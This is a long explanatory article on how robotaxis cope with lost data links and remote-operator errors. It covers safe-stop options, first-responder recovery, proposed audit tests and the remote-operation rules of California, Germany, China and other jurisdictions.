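To prepare for the evening, Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to move stuck vehicles by hand. Even so, reports of stalled Waymos arrived more than two hours before the fireworks began. Several had run out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours.

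A remote operator can't move a car with a dead battery, however good the connection is. Waymo said only that "a number of factors" had caused the problems, so overloaded operators or a congested mobile network may have contributed elsewhere that night. To avoid stranding the cars whose batteries died, Waymo would have needed to send them to charge before the crowds arrived or keep them out of the area.

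## Requiring a safe stop that needs no operator

Some requests will get no answer, however many operators and mobile carriers a company pays for. The ADS then has to choose on its own whether to drive on with care, pull over, stop in its lane, or wait for help. The choice depends mostly on what has failed.

| Option | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on with care | Sensors that see far enough ahead, its position on the map, a working computer | It enters a scene it doesn't understand |
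| Pull over | All of that, plus a clear view to the side and behind, and a space to stop in | It cuts across a cyclist or blocks a ramp |
| Stop in its lane | Brakes, and enough vision and steering to hold the lane for a few seconds | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Wait | Power, sensors that can spot approaching danger, and a time limit | Nobody ever answers |

A fault in the link alone shouldn't rule out any of these. When the modem fails, the cameras, onboard map, computer and brakes still work, so a car that was driving safely can continue to the next parking space. In Wuhan, losing the connection was itself apparently what made cars stop in fast lanes. A car that was already stuck when the link failed has fewer choices, but it can often still pull over. For example, it can park before it reaches a set of cones without knowing which lane they close.

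A perception fault is more limiting, because the car needs to see more of its surroundings to pull over than to stop in its lane. It may have to cross a cycle lane or another lane of traffic. If mud covers the sensors on its right side, the ADS can't rule out a cyclist there, so braking gently in its lane is probably safer, even though the car then blocks the road. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the software misidentified which part of the car had hit a pedestrian, then pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian along the road.

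Many sensor faults are only partial. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal under which a car with a shortened detection range keeps driving, but only in a reduced set of conditions. Speed is the obvious thing to reduce, since the car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see:

visible distance ≥ speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car with a clear view of 20 m can stop within that distance from up to about 24 mph. With 10 m the limit is 16 mph, which may be enough to reach a side street but is dangerously slow on a motorway.

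Driving on is also risky because the ADS may fail to recognise that it should stop. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. There is no sign that a lost link caused either incident, but a car without a link can't get an operator's help with a doubtful scene. It should therefore leave the motorway at the next exit instead of finishing the trip.

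### Losing the link during remote driving

If the data link fails during remote driving, the moving car has no driver. J3016's definition of remote driving doesn't require the car to have an automated driving system (ADS). Without one, the car can't keep driving or look for a place to pull over, so it can only brake.

Many remotely driven cars are designed to brake to a standstill as soon as they lose their connection. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) looked at how this affects the car behind. A driver following a car towards a red light or a child in the road can see why it might brake, but can't see that it has lost its connection.

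The simulation started from about 186,000 moments in drone recordings of cars following one another on a straight city street with a 50 km/h (31 mph) limit. In each run, the car in front lost its link and braked either at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, or at half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and then braked firmly.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Runs with a collision, firm braking in front | Runs with a collision, half as hard |
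|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

A second model, in which the driver behind brakes more gradually, gave worse results. When the car in front braked firmly and the driver behind took two seconds to react, the cars collided in 73% of runs. American highway designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to perceive and react, so the reaction times in the lower rows of the table are plausible.

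If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs extra room only for the distance it covers before its driver reacts:

gap needed = speed × reaction time

At 50 km/h and two seconds, that is 28 m. The 49% in the table therefore roughly means that half the drivers on that street were less than two seconds behind the car in front. The formula also explains why braking harder made little difference when both cars did it. With the second driver model and a one-second reaction, almost doubling both cars' braking rate raised the share of collisions only from 9% to 10%.

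These percentages are not crash rates, because many of the starting moments come a fraction of a second apart from the same pair of cars, and the simulation doesn't model how often links fail or how often another car is close behind. It also leaves out automatic emergency braking in the following car, which could prevent or soften many of the collisions. But the simulation shows that a company can't assume braking to a stop is safe just because it happens in a city.

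Braking more gently lowers the risk of being hit from behind but raises the risk of hitting something ahead. From 50 km/h, a car braking at the lower rate needs 57 m to stop instead of 28 m, and nobody is steering. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the operator keeps that path clear. If the corridor is long, the operator has to drive very slowly or can't keep it clear at all, for example on a street narrowed by parked cars. If it is short, the car has to brake hard, which again endangers the driver behind. The corridor also can't account for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

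Brettin and colleagues explain that ordinary driver-assistance features can't take over when the data link fails either. Automatic emergency braking reacts to an imminent collision and doesn't drive the car. Lane-keeping and similar features need a driver to supervise them, and the car has no driver once the link is lost.

The car also needs a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. If it waits one second without data before braking, it travels 14 m at 50 km/h with nobody driving. If it waits only a tenth of a second, ordinary data delays will cause needless stops, each with some risk of a rear-end collision.

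Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving makes it easier to stop safely without an operator. At that speed, a car braking firmly stops in about 3 m, and a following driver who takes two seconds to react needs a gap of only 9 m. Tesla's cars also have an automated driving system that might take over, although operators drive only when it has failed to get the car moving.

### Limiting remote operation to places where the car can stop itself

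Brettin and colleagues' 2026 paper is about that last difficulty, and uses the example of a car that loses its link in roadworks. They write that some would call it a paradox to rely on the ADS for such a critical manoeuvre outside the conditions it was built for.

They propose that remote operation should have an operational design domain of its own. Companies currently tend to choose where to allow it by measuring the network. Under the proposal, the test would be whether the car could reach a minimal risk condition in that place with no connection at all. The rule would apply to remote assistance as well as remote driving, and it works like this:

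1. The manufacturer lists the conditions in which the ADS can drive and can also stop the car safely after a fault.
2. It makes a second list of the conditions in which something on board can stop the car safely while an operator is helping. This could be a separate system built only for stopping, so the second list can include conditions that the first leaves out.
3. When the ADS nears the edge of its own domain, it hands over to an operator if the conditions ahead are on the second list. If they aren't, the car stops while it is still inside the first.
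4. If the link fails while the operator is in charge, the onboard system stops the car.
5. When the operator nears the edge of the second domain, the ADS takes the car back if it can. Otherwise the car stops before it crosses the edge.

Beyond that edge, nothing on the car is designed to stop it safely, and a lost link leaves it in what the paper calls an "undefined state". A car can cross the edge because neither the software nor the operator noticed it, or because the operator chose to. Brettin and colleagues advise against crossing it deliberately but allow for exceptions such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

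One example is a German highway with an 80 km/h limit. The automated driving system (ADS) can drive there in dry weather. The remote system can also operate in rain, and so can the car's ability to stop itself. None of these functions works in snow. In summer, an authority could permit the car to use the road, with the ADS driving in sunshine and an operator helping when it rains. If it unexpectedly began to snow, the car would stop as the first flakes fell. In winter, the authority might refuse permission, because snow is likely and an operator could not provide a real backup in it.

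The main attraction of this requirement is that the safety argument depends on a part of the car that the maker can test, rather than on the mobile network. The service still needs a good enough connection, but losing it becomes an inconvenience.

However, the highway is a thought experiment, and the paper doesn't describe a working system that can stop a car in rain its ADS can't drive in. Whether such systems are feasible probably depends on why the ADS needs help. If it can detect the cones and workers but can't find a path through, stopping behind the cones should be much easier than continuing. If heavy rain has blinded its cameras, a stopping system that uses the same cameras won't work either. The stopping system would need radar or some other sensor that still works, or the second list would be no longer than the first.

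Brettin and colleagues also concede that a system that can always stop the car safely without relying on a driver is itself a Level 4 system, which a robotaxi is supposed to have already. A company that hoped to use remote operators in place of the hardest parts of Level 4 would still have to build some of those parts. It would also have to give up the popular claim that a remote operator can extend the ADS's domain to anywhere a person could drive.

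Sharp limits also cause trouble when latency hovers around them. If remote operation is allowed only below 250 ms, for example, the car could cross the limit many times a minute. A simple remedy is to end remote operation when latency rises above 250 ms, but not let it resume until latency has stayed below, say, 200 ms for a while.

Even a company that rejects the proposal could say where its car would stop if the link failed halfway through each kind of manoeuvre its operators assist with. "It performs a controlled stop" is a poor answer, because a car passing a parked lorry could stop on the wrong side of the road.

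### When the stop is the hazard

Reaching a standstill is not always enough. A car can meet J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition while blocking an ambulance.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 entries from news reports, public hearings and city documents, and sorts them by whether the fault lay in perception (what the vehicle detected), planning (what it decided) or control (how it carried out the decision). Many fall under two headings.

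In the clearest case, from Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Tandon and colleagues classify this under perception and planning, because the car neither recognised the emergency nor made room for it. In another Austin case, several robotaxis pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Stopping was sensible, but choosing those places to stop was a planning fault.

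The collection is weaker as evidence about stopping than its title suggests. In four of the 11 entries, a car's movement caused at least part of the trouble. One of these cars drove away from police officers, and another, operated by Cruise, dragged a pedestrian. A further entry concerns a food delivery robot that held up a fire engine. The paper also acknowledges that the sample is small and that companies and cities report such incidents inconsistently, so the collection can't show how often a stop does harm or how many crashes stopping has prevented.

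An incident in San Diego shows more clearly how stopping can become the danger. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, a Waymo became stranded on a level crossing in November 2026. With the gates down and the lights flashing, it reversed through a barrier to clear the tracks, and there is no report that a train hit it. Breaking the barrier was far better than staying on the tracks. A car that treats stopping as the end of its task, or that waits for permission before moving again, could have been hit.

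A stopped car needs to keep checking whether its position is still acceptable. The onboard map can mark some places in advance as places never to stop, such as level crossings, fire station exits and motorway ramps. Others become dangerous later, when a siren approaches or smoke drifts across the road. To move away from these, the ADS needs working sensors and some permission to move, which is difficult if it stopped because it couldn't rely on its sensors.

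Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand people in the street better. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. They also recommend giving cars official data on roadworks, teaching them to follow spoken instructions, and improving remote assistance. Better remote assistance would help on an ordinary day, but it wouldn't help a car that stopped because it couldn't reach an operator.

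### Level 3 or Level 4

Under the automation levels defined in J3016, a Level 3 system does all the driving in its domain but relies on a person who is ready to take over when alerted, while a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as Level 4 because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over.

Smith isn't sure the Level 4 label always fits. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help, he considers it Level 4. But if it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. In that case the car has stopped driving until a remote operator resolves the problem.

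The argument depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition. If any stationary car qualifies, a robotaxi stopped in a junction has reached one and stays at Level 4. Smith has spent four years pushing for J3016 to set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count.

Koopman suggests that a Waymo asking for help arguably drops even lower, to Level 2, for a few tens of seconds and then returns to Level 4. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a person supervises and is the driver. On this view, the remote operator is briefly responsible for the car, which contradicts Waymo's claim in *Advice, not control*.

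Waymo defends waiting as the cautious choice. Its blog post about the San Francisco blackout, which Smith quotes, describes the confirmation check at dark traffic lights as a way to make "the safest choice". In its filing with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, the company writes that the operator verifies that going ahead is "safe and appropriate". If the cars can handle dark signals without help, as Waymo maintains, then the ADS was able to drive on and asked only for confirmation, which doesn't sound like Level 3.

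Waymo's argument is stronger for a wait of a few seconds, since careful drivers also hesitate at a dark junction. But no careful driver would wait there for several minutes because someone hadn't answered a call, and some Waymos did roughly that during the blackout. A car that could have crossed safely but stayed because no reply came was relying on the operator in practice, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

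A time limit would answer most of Smith's objection and let Waymo keep its check. After, say, 15 seconds without a reply, the car would treat the junction as a four-way stop if its own evidence was good enough, and otherwise pull over. The right action after the limit depends on what the car was asking about. A car unsure about a dark signal can look for a gap, while one unsure about a stopped school bus should stay where it is.

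The label affects what people expect of the remote operations office. Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs stricter safeguards when nobody is on board than when the car has a safety driver. If a robotaxi were really Level 3, its data link and its operators' workload would be as important to safety as an alert driver is in other Level 3 cars.

### People who move the car by hand

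A car that has stopped badly and can't free itself needs a person at the scene. A plan Waymo filed in Texas divides this work among three teams. Remote assistance passes calls from first responders to the Event Response team, which is also remote. That team talks to the police or firefighters, confirms that the car will stay stopped, and explains how to disengage the system, disconnect the power or take manual control. Roadside assistance crews go to the car and can move it.

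Police and firefighters often reach a stuck robotaxi first. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which first responders had to deal with a stuck Waymo. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, the highway patrol turned traffic around, but a Waymo with a passenger inside couldn't turn around. A Waymo employee asked officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger. Margulis, who covered the incident for The Almanac, said local fire crews had done some training with Waymo.

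Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at the March hearing on the blackout that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", Futurism reports. Waymo's representatives agreed that responders shouldn't have to do this, according to SFCTA. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

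Police officers need Waymo's permission before they can move one of its cars. Under a Culver City Police Department training bulletin (2024), an officer calls a toll-free number or presses a button on the steering wheel to start a call from inside the car. The officer then gives their identity and asks the Waymo representative to authorise manual mode. An officer who calls the toll-free number must also give the car's licence plate or location. The officer can drive the car out of the road only after the representative has switched off autonomous driving.

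On a normal day, this probably takes a few minutes. Some check is needed because otherwise anyone could climb in and drive off, and because a firefighter leaning through the window needs to know that the car won't move. But both routes depend on a company representative. In the blackout, the same surge of requests that delayed answers to the cars also slowed the hotline, so manual recovery, which should have made up for those delays, had to wait for the company too.

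If the car has lost its connection, the steering-wheel button can't open a call. An officer may still reach the representative by mobile phone, but the representative can't deliver the authorisation if it has to travel to the car over the failed link. A car without a connection is the most likely to need moving by hand, but it might also be the hardest to move.

Roadside crews avoid some of this if they can unlock manual driving without the office, but there are only so many crews. If ten crews had split the blackout's 63 or more manual retrievals, at 45 minutes per car including the drive through gridlock, the last car would have waited more than five hours.

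Hand signals would be quicker, since an officer could wave the car forward without touching it. A TÜV SÜD review cited by Tandon and colleagues found that some robotaxis could respond to traffic police. But in November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars, partly because they struggle at junctions where an officer or city worker is directing traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Until that improves, officers can't depend on hand signals to clear an ambulance's path.

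Companies could instead give fire and police services a way to release a car locally, such as a key card that works by short-range radio and needs no call. To limit theft, the car could cap its speed at walking pace in this mode, sound an alarm and record whose card released it. A car without a data link can't check whether the company has cancelled a lost card, so cards would need to expire every few weeks. A card also wouldn't help with a vehicle like Zoox's, which has no steering wheel, unless the maker added a simple control for rolling it to the kerb.

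## Auditing a remote operation against tests and rules

Most of what the public knows about how robotaxis cope with a lost data link or a wrong answer from a remote operator comes from company letters, or from investigations after something went wrong. An auditor with access to the cars can test this without waiting for an accident, because most of these failures are easy to cause on purpose.

The audit needs a closed track, a few cars running the same software as the public fleet, and remote operators on an ordinary shift who don't know which requests are tests. It also needs four synchronized recordings: the car's log, the operator's screen, the company's server log, and video from a camera beside the track. Before starting, the auditor should write down what counts as a pass, because someone can nearly always argue afterwards that a bad stop was reasonable.

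### Six tests

The time limits in this table are suggestions.

| Test | Pass condition | Record to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link mid-trip | The car drives on or stops clear of traffic, and the control centre notices within ten seconds | Every lost connection in the past year, with what the car was doing and how long it stood in a lane |
| Obscure a camera | The ADS reports the fault, or the operator declines to release the car | Camera faults, by who found them first: the ADS, an operator or the depot |
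| Delay the video | The workstation shows the picture's age, and the car rejects answers older than the company's limit | One-way latency in each direction during requests: the level that 99.9% of messages stay below, and the worst case |
| Give a wrong answer | The car stays where it is until someone corrects the answer | Wrong-answer rate for each type of request |
| Flood the centre with requests | No car waits in a lane for more than two minutes, and the emergency line still answers | Requests, answers and free operators for each minute of the year's worst hour |
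| Fail two of these together | The car stops without endangering anyone, and a crew sets out even if the car can't call for one | Every incident in which two of these faults overlapped |

The auditor should test loss of the link both by unplugging the modem and by having the company's server silently discard the data. The car detects an unplugged modem at once. When the server discards the data, the modem still shows a strong signal, so the car can detect the failure only from the missing replies. The auditor should run both tests while the car is driving normally, while it is waiting for an operator's answer, and while it is halfway round a parked lorry on a path an operator suggested. A car that was driving normally fails if it stops dead in its lane, because it did not need an operator.

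The same test includes restoring the link. If the operator clicked "proceed" just before the cut, the click may sit in a buffer and reach the car a minute later, after the gap in traffic has closed, and the car should discard it.

The auditor should smear grease on a camera lens so that the picture is blurred but still believable. This is closer to what mud does than covering the lens with black tape, which is too easy a test because software can detect a black picture. The grease affects both the ADS and the operator. The auditor should then clean the lens and replay the last ten seconds of video in a loop on the operator's screen alone. The picture will look perfect, but it won't show a dummy that testers push in front of the car. The workstation should warn the operator that the video isn't live, and the ADS should keep the car from moving.

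A remote driver can feel a delay because the car responds late to the wheel, but someone advising a stopped car can't, since nothing on the screen depends on their actions. The auditor can add delay in half-second steps without telling the operator, and note whether the workstation raises an alarm before the operator gives an out-of-date answer. The latency record should cover only periods when a car was asking for help. If 0.5% of a company's messages came from cars asking for help in crowds, and each took two seconds to arrive, the company could still truthfully report that 99% of its messages arrive within 200 ms.

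To test how the car handles a wrong answer, the auditor needs one operator who knows about the test. The operator first approves a path through a parked van, which almost any ADS should refuse. Then the car stops at a mock school bus with its stop arms out, and the operator replies that the signals are off. Many cars would probably drive on, as the Waymo did in Austin. If a car does, the company can't count the ADS's check as a safeguard for that type of question, and it needs a second person or a rule that keeps the car stopped.

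To estimate the wrong-answer rate, the auditor can draw a random sample of real requests and have other people answer them from the recordings, with plenty of time and without seeing the original answers. If 3 of 300 original answers are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. Each type of request needs its own sample, because in a combined rate, correct answers about clean cabins will obscure mistakes about traffic signals.

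The auditor can use simulated cars to flood the centre with requests, as long as spare operators are standing by for the real ones. The auditor should include scenes with known answers and compare the error rate with that of a quiet hour, since a centre could clear its queue quickly by answering carelessly. In their study for MITRE, Rudin and colleagues want every operations centre to have a continuity plan that covers alternate sites and staffing. The auditor could test this plan by closing one centre halfway through the flood of requests.

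A car can pass each of these tests separately because when one safeguard fails, another still works. If mud blocks the cameras on its right side, the car stops in its lane and alerts an operator, who sends a crew. If the link fails instead, the car uses those cameras to pull over. If both happen, the car can't see well enough to pull over and can't report that it is stuck. The control centre then has to notice that it has lost contact with the car and send a crew to its last known position.

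Five faults make ten pairs, and the best pairs to test first are those that one event could cause, such as a lost link and a flood of requests in a blackout, or a smeared camera and delayed video in a storm. A smeared camera and a wrong answer from the operator also make a revealing pair, because the blur makes the mistake more likely and removes the evidence the ADS would need to reject it.

These tests can find design faults but can't establish how often anything fails. Sixty clean runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%, so the rates have to come from the company's records. The companies withheld such figures from Senator Markey, but an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. If the company keeps no such records, the auditor should count that as a failed test.

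### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, applies the same remote operator requirements as its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

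To deploy driverless cars, a company must certify that each car has a link for requesting and receiving remote help, and that passengers can talk to someone if the car fails. It must monitor the car and the link continuously, using a "redundant communications network", and describe what the automated driving system does if the link weakens or fails. These rules should exclude a company that has one SIM card per car and no plan for losing the connection, but they might allow one whose two carriers share a mast, because they don't define "redundant". A description of how the car responds is also much weaker evidence than a test.

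The rules take a similar approach to latency. Each company must describe its safety case, a structured argument that its cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The description must include the average and maximum latency between the car and its remote assistants, and explain how the company tested that its operations can tolerate those delays. That is more than Tesla or Aurora told Markey. But the rules set no upper limit on latency and don't define where the timing should start.

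The figures can also go out of date. A deployment permit has no expiry date, and the company has to update its safety case only for certain changes, such as a new area or a much higher top speed. For testing permits, the California DMV proposed requiring companies to submit an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal after companies objected to the burden, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

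A company must also explain how it assigns requests and how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but there is no minimum number. An auditor who obtains this explanation should check whether it assumes that cars need help independently of one another, because a staffing plan based on that assumption will fail in a blackout.

Remote drivers need a California DMV permit, at least three years with a valid licence and a fairly clean driving record. Remote assistants need training for each type of request and a valid driving licence, but the rules don't specify which country must have issued it. The DMV originally proposed permits for assistants too. It says it dropped the idea after comments that assistants don't perform the driving task, and because staff turnover is too high.

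Koopman's argument that a harmful answer carries a safety duty counts against that reasoning, but the permits would probably have made little difference. They were meant to help the DMV check driving records, which wouldn't show who is likely to misread a school bus. The requirement that every assistant be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it stopped is probably more useful. That power is also hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that assistants only advise.

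The rules are weakest on the reporting of stopped cars. Companies in commercial service must send the California DMV a quarterly list of "vehicle immobilizations". For each one, they report how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres. However, the DMV counts a stop only if the car was in an active traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

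Under this definition, only about 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout could have counted, because the other cars later drove on by themselves. A robotaxi could block a junction for an hour while it waited for an answer, drive off when the answer came, and never appear on the list. Waymo's separate reports to the state's utilities regulator should include such a stop, but the company claims that those reports are confidential.

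The list also has no field for the cause. "Loss of communication" is an option on a different form, which covers system failures where a test driver or the person in a Level 3 car took over. An auditor who wants to know how many driverless cars stopped because of a lost link needs the company's own logs.

The requirement for data recorders has a similar gap. Cars must store their sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise crash, the dragging came after the collision. The requirement also doesn't cover the operator's screen, although the DMV can ask for more information after a crash.

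Some newer rules address problems emergency services have had with robotaxis. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to deploy robotaxis must certify that remote staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road. During the blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Within two minutes of an official's message, the company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area. An auditor can check both limits during the flood test. But the two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, so the company could comply even if a car with a dead link stayed next to a fire.

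The company does the testing and certifies the results, though the DMV can bring in outside experts to review the safety case. Before applying, a robotaxi company must normally drive at least 50,000 test miles on public roads. At an average of 15 mph, that takes about 3,300 hours. If a double fault occurs once every 3,300 hours on average, there is a 37% chance that it will never occur during the tests. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have one about three times a day.

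Once a problem appears, the California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or restrict its cars in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It can impose a restriction immediately if it decides that the company's cars pose an imminent hazard.

### Germany's rules for remote driving

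Germany regulates remote driving more strictly. Its ordinance, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and runs for five years, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. It covers cars that a person steers remotely and doesn't change Germany's separate law on automated driving, so it would apply to Tesla operators who drive a car remotely as a last resort, but probably not to someone answering a query from a Waymo car.

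The remote driver is legally the driver whenever they are controlling the car or should be, so they remain responsible even if they look away from the screen. Both the driver and the equipment must be in Germany. Drivers must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years, and complete training that includes the causes of latency and how to compensate for it.

The ordinance expresses latency as the distance in metres that the car travels without the driver's control because of the transmission delay. This is more useful than milliseconds alone because the same delay is much more dangerous at a higher speed. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a delay of 250 ms amounts to 3.5 m. But an auditor still has to ask what the company counts as transmission. At 50 km/h, the one-way delay in the Luxembourg tests would amount to about 2.8 m with the camera and screen included, but only about 0.35 m for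 the network alone.

The definition of a safe stop is also stricter than the one in J3016. The car must stop in as safe a place as possible, with due regard for traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. The stranded cars in Wuhan had their hazard lights on, but a fast lane is unlikely to be the safest possible place to stop.

A regional authority has to approve the area where each car will operate, and it must withdraw the approval if the company no longer has enough qualified drivers. When the authority judges whether an area is suitable, it disregards shortcomings that appear only through force majeure or in exceptional circumstances. A mobile network that fails only during floods could therefore pass. This exclusion leaves out the sudden events in which the car and its operator are most likely to fail together, though it may be reasonable for a company that stops its service when a flood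 is forecast.

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr also requires companies to have independent researchers study how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers themselves. Interim reports are due every year and a final report after three years, so the first final reports are unlikely before December 2028. In the meantime, the federal vehicle authority can demand access to a company's software and algorithms, which would be very useful for the tests above.

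### China, Britain, the UN and Washington

China's draft standard comes closest to addressing what went wrong in Wuhan. It requires the automated driving system (ADS) to carry out a reasonable control strategy using only its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing the problem to a remote operator. According to 凤凰网科技, the drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, and it will be mandatory if the government adopts it.

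The standard's effect depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". The cars in Wuhan apparently followed an onboard strategy too, which was to stop where they were. That could happen again if inspectors accept any controlled stop, whereas requiring a car that was driving normally to continue to a safe place would remove the most damaging dependence on the link. The reported wording does not address a wrong answer that arrives promptly over a good connection.

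Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up licences for companies that operate cars with nobody on board responsible for the driving. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations, so an auditor there also needs to read those regulations and the licence conditions. The regulation UN negotiators drafted for automated driving relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. This approach would reveal shared failures only if the safety case treats the car, the link and the operator as one system.

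In the United States, the main federal source of data is NHTSA's order requiring companies to report crashes. If NHTSA withdraws the order, companies in California must keep reporting to the state as the June 2025 version required. But crash reports leave out a car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Markey's planned bill would cover remote operators directly.

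### Voluntary checks

Rudin and colleagues recommend that companies develop, test and run remote assistance as a safety-critical activity until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. This puts the burden of proof on the company. The DMV reasoned the opposite way about permits, starting from the idea that assistants don't drive. MITRE produced the study with time and expertise from industry partners, so companies can't easily dismiss the advice as coming from hostile outsiders.

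The study proposes ten measures of an operations centre's performance, including the response time for stopped cars, the number of cars that needed recovery, disruptions to emergency services, collisions involving remote assistance, forced stops and the centre's own downtime. An auditor could use most of these without changing them. The main omission is wrong answers that don't lead to a collision. The Austin school bus case would probably not have counted under any of the ten, unless the company treated it as a repeated incident.

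TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo is harder to assess. One of its aims was to confirm that the operators' work counts as remote assistance, which an auditor could do without interrupting the data link. Anyone relying on the audit has good reason to ask Waymo which failures TÜV SÜD deliberately caused, and whether it ever caused two at once.

The California DMV writes that the list of core safety information in its safety-case requirements reflects the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose document TÜV SÜD used in Waymo's private audit. Relying on the consortium is not improper, since the companies know their systems best. But it makes the state's review and the private audit less independent than they look, and both could overlook a problem that the consortium overlooked.

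| Rule or check | Would probably catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Cars with only one network, a slow emergency line, cars that someone had to fetch | Two networks on one mast, long waits that end by themselves, wrong answers without a crash |
| Germany's ordinance | Too few remote drivers, remote driving from abroad, a network that is poor on ordinary days | A network that fails in a disaster, most remote assistance |
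| China's draft standard | Cars that can't cope without the link | Wrong answers, a dirty camera that misleads both the car and the operator |
| The ten measures from Rudin and colleagues | Slow rescues, failures at the operations centre | Wrong answers without a collision |
| TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo | Remote driving that a company calls assistance | Any shared failure that the auditors didn't test |

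California could close much of its gap by changing one form. The form would require companies to list every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, however it ended, and to state whether the car was waiting for an operator's answer and whether its data link was working. The DMV could then see how often the car and its operator fail together. The companies should already have this information in their logs.
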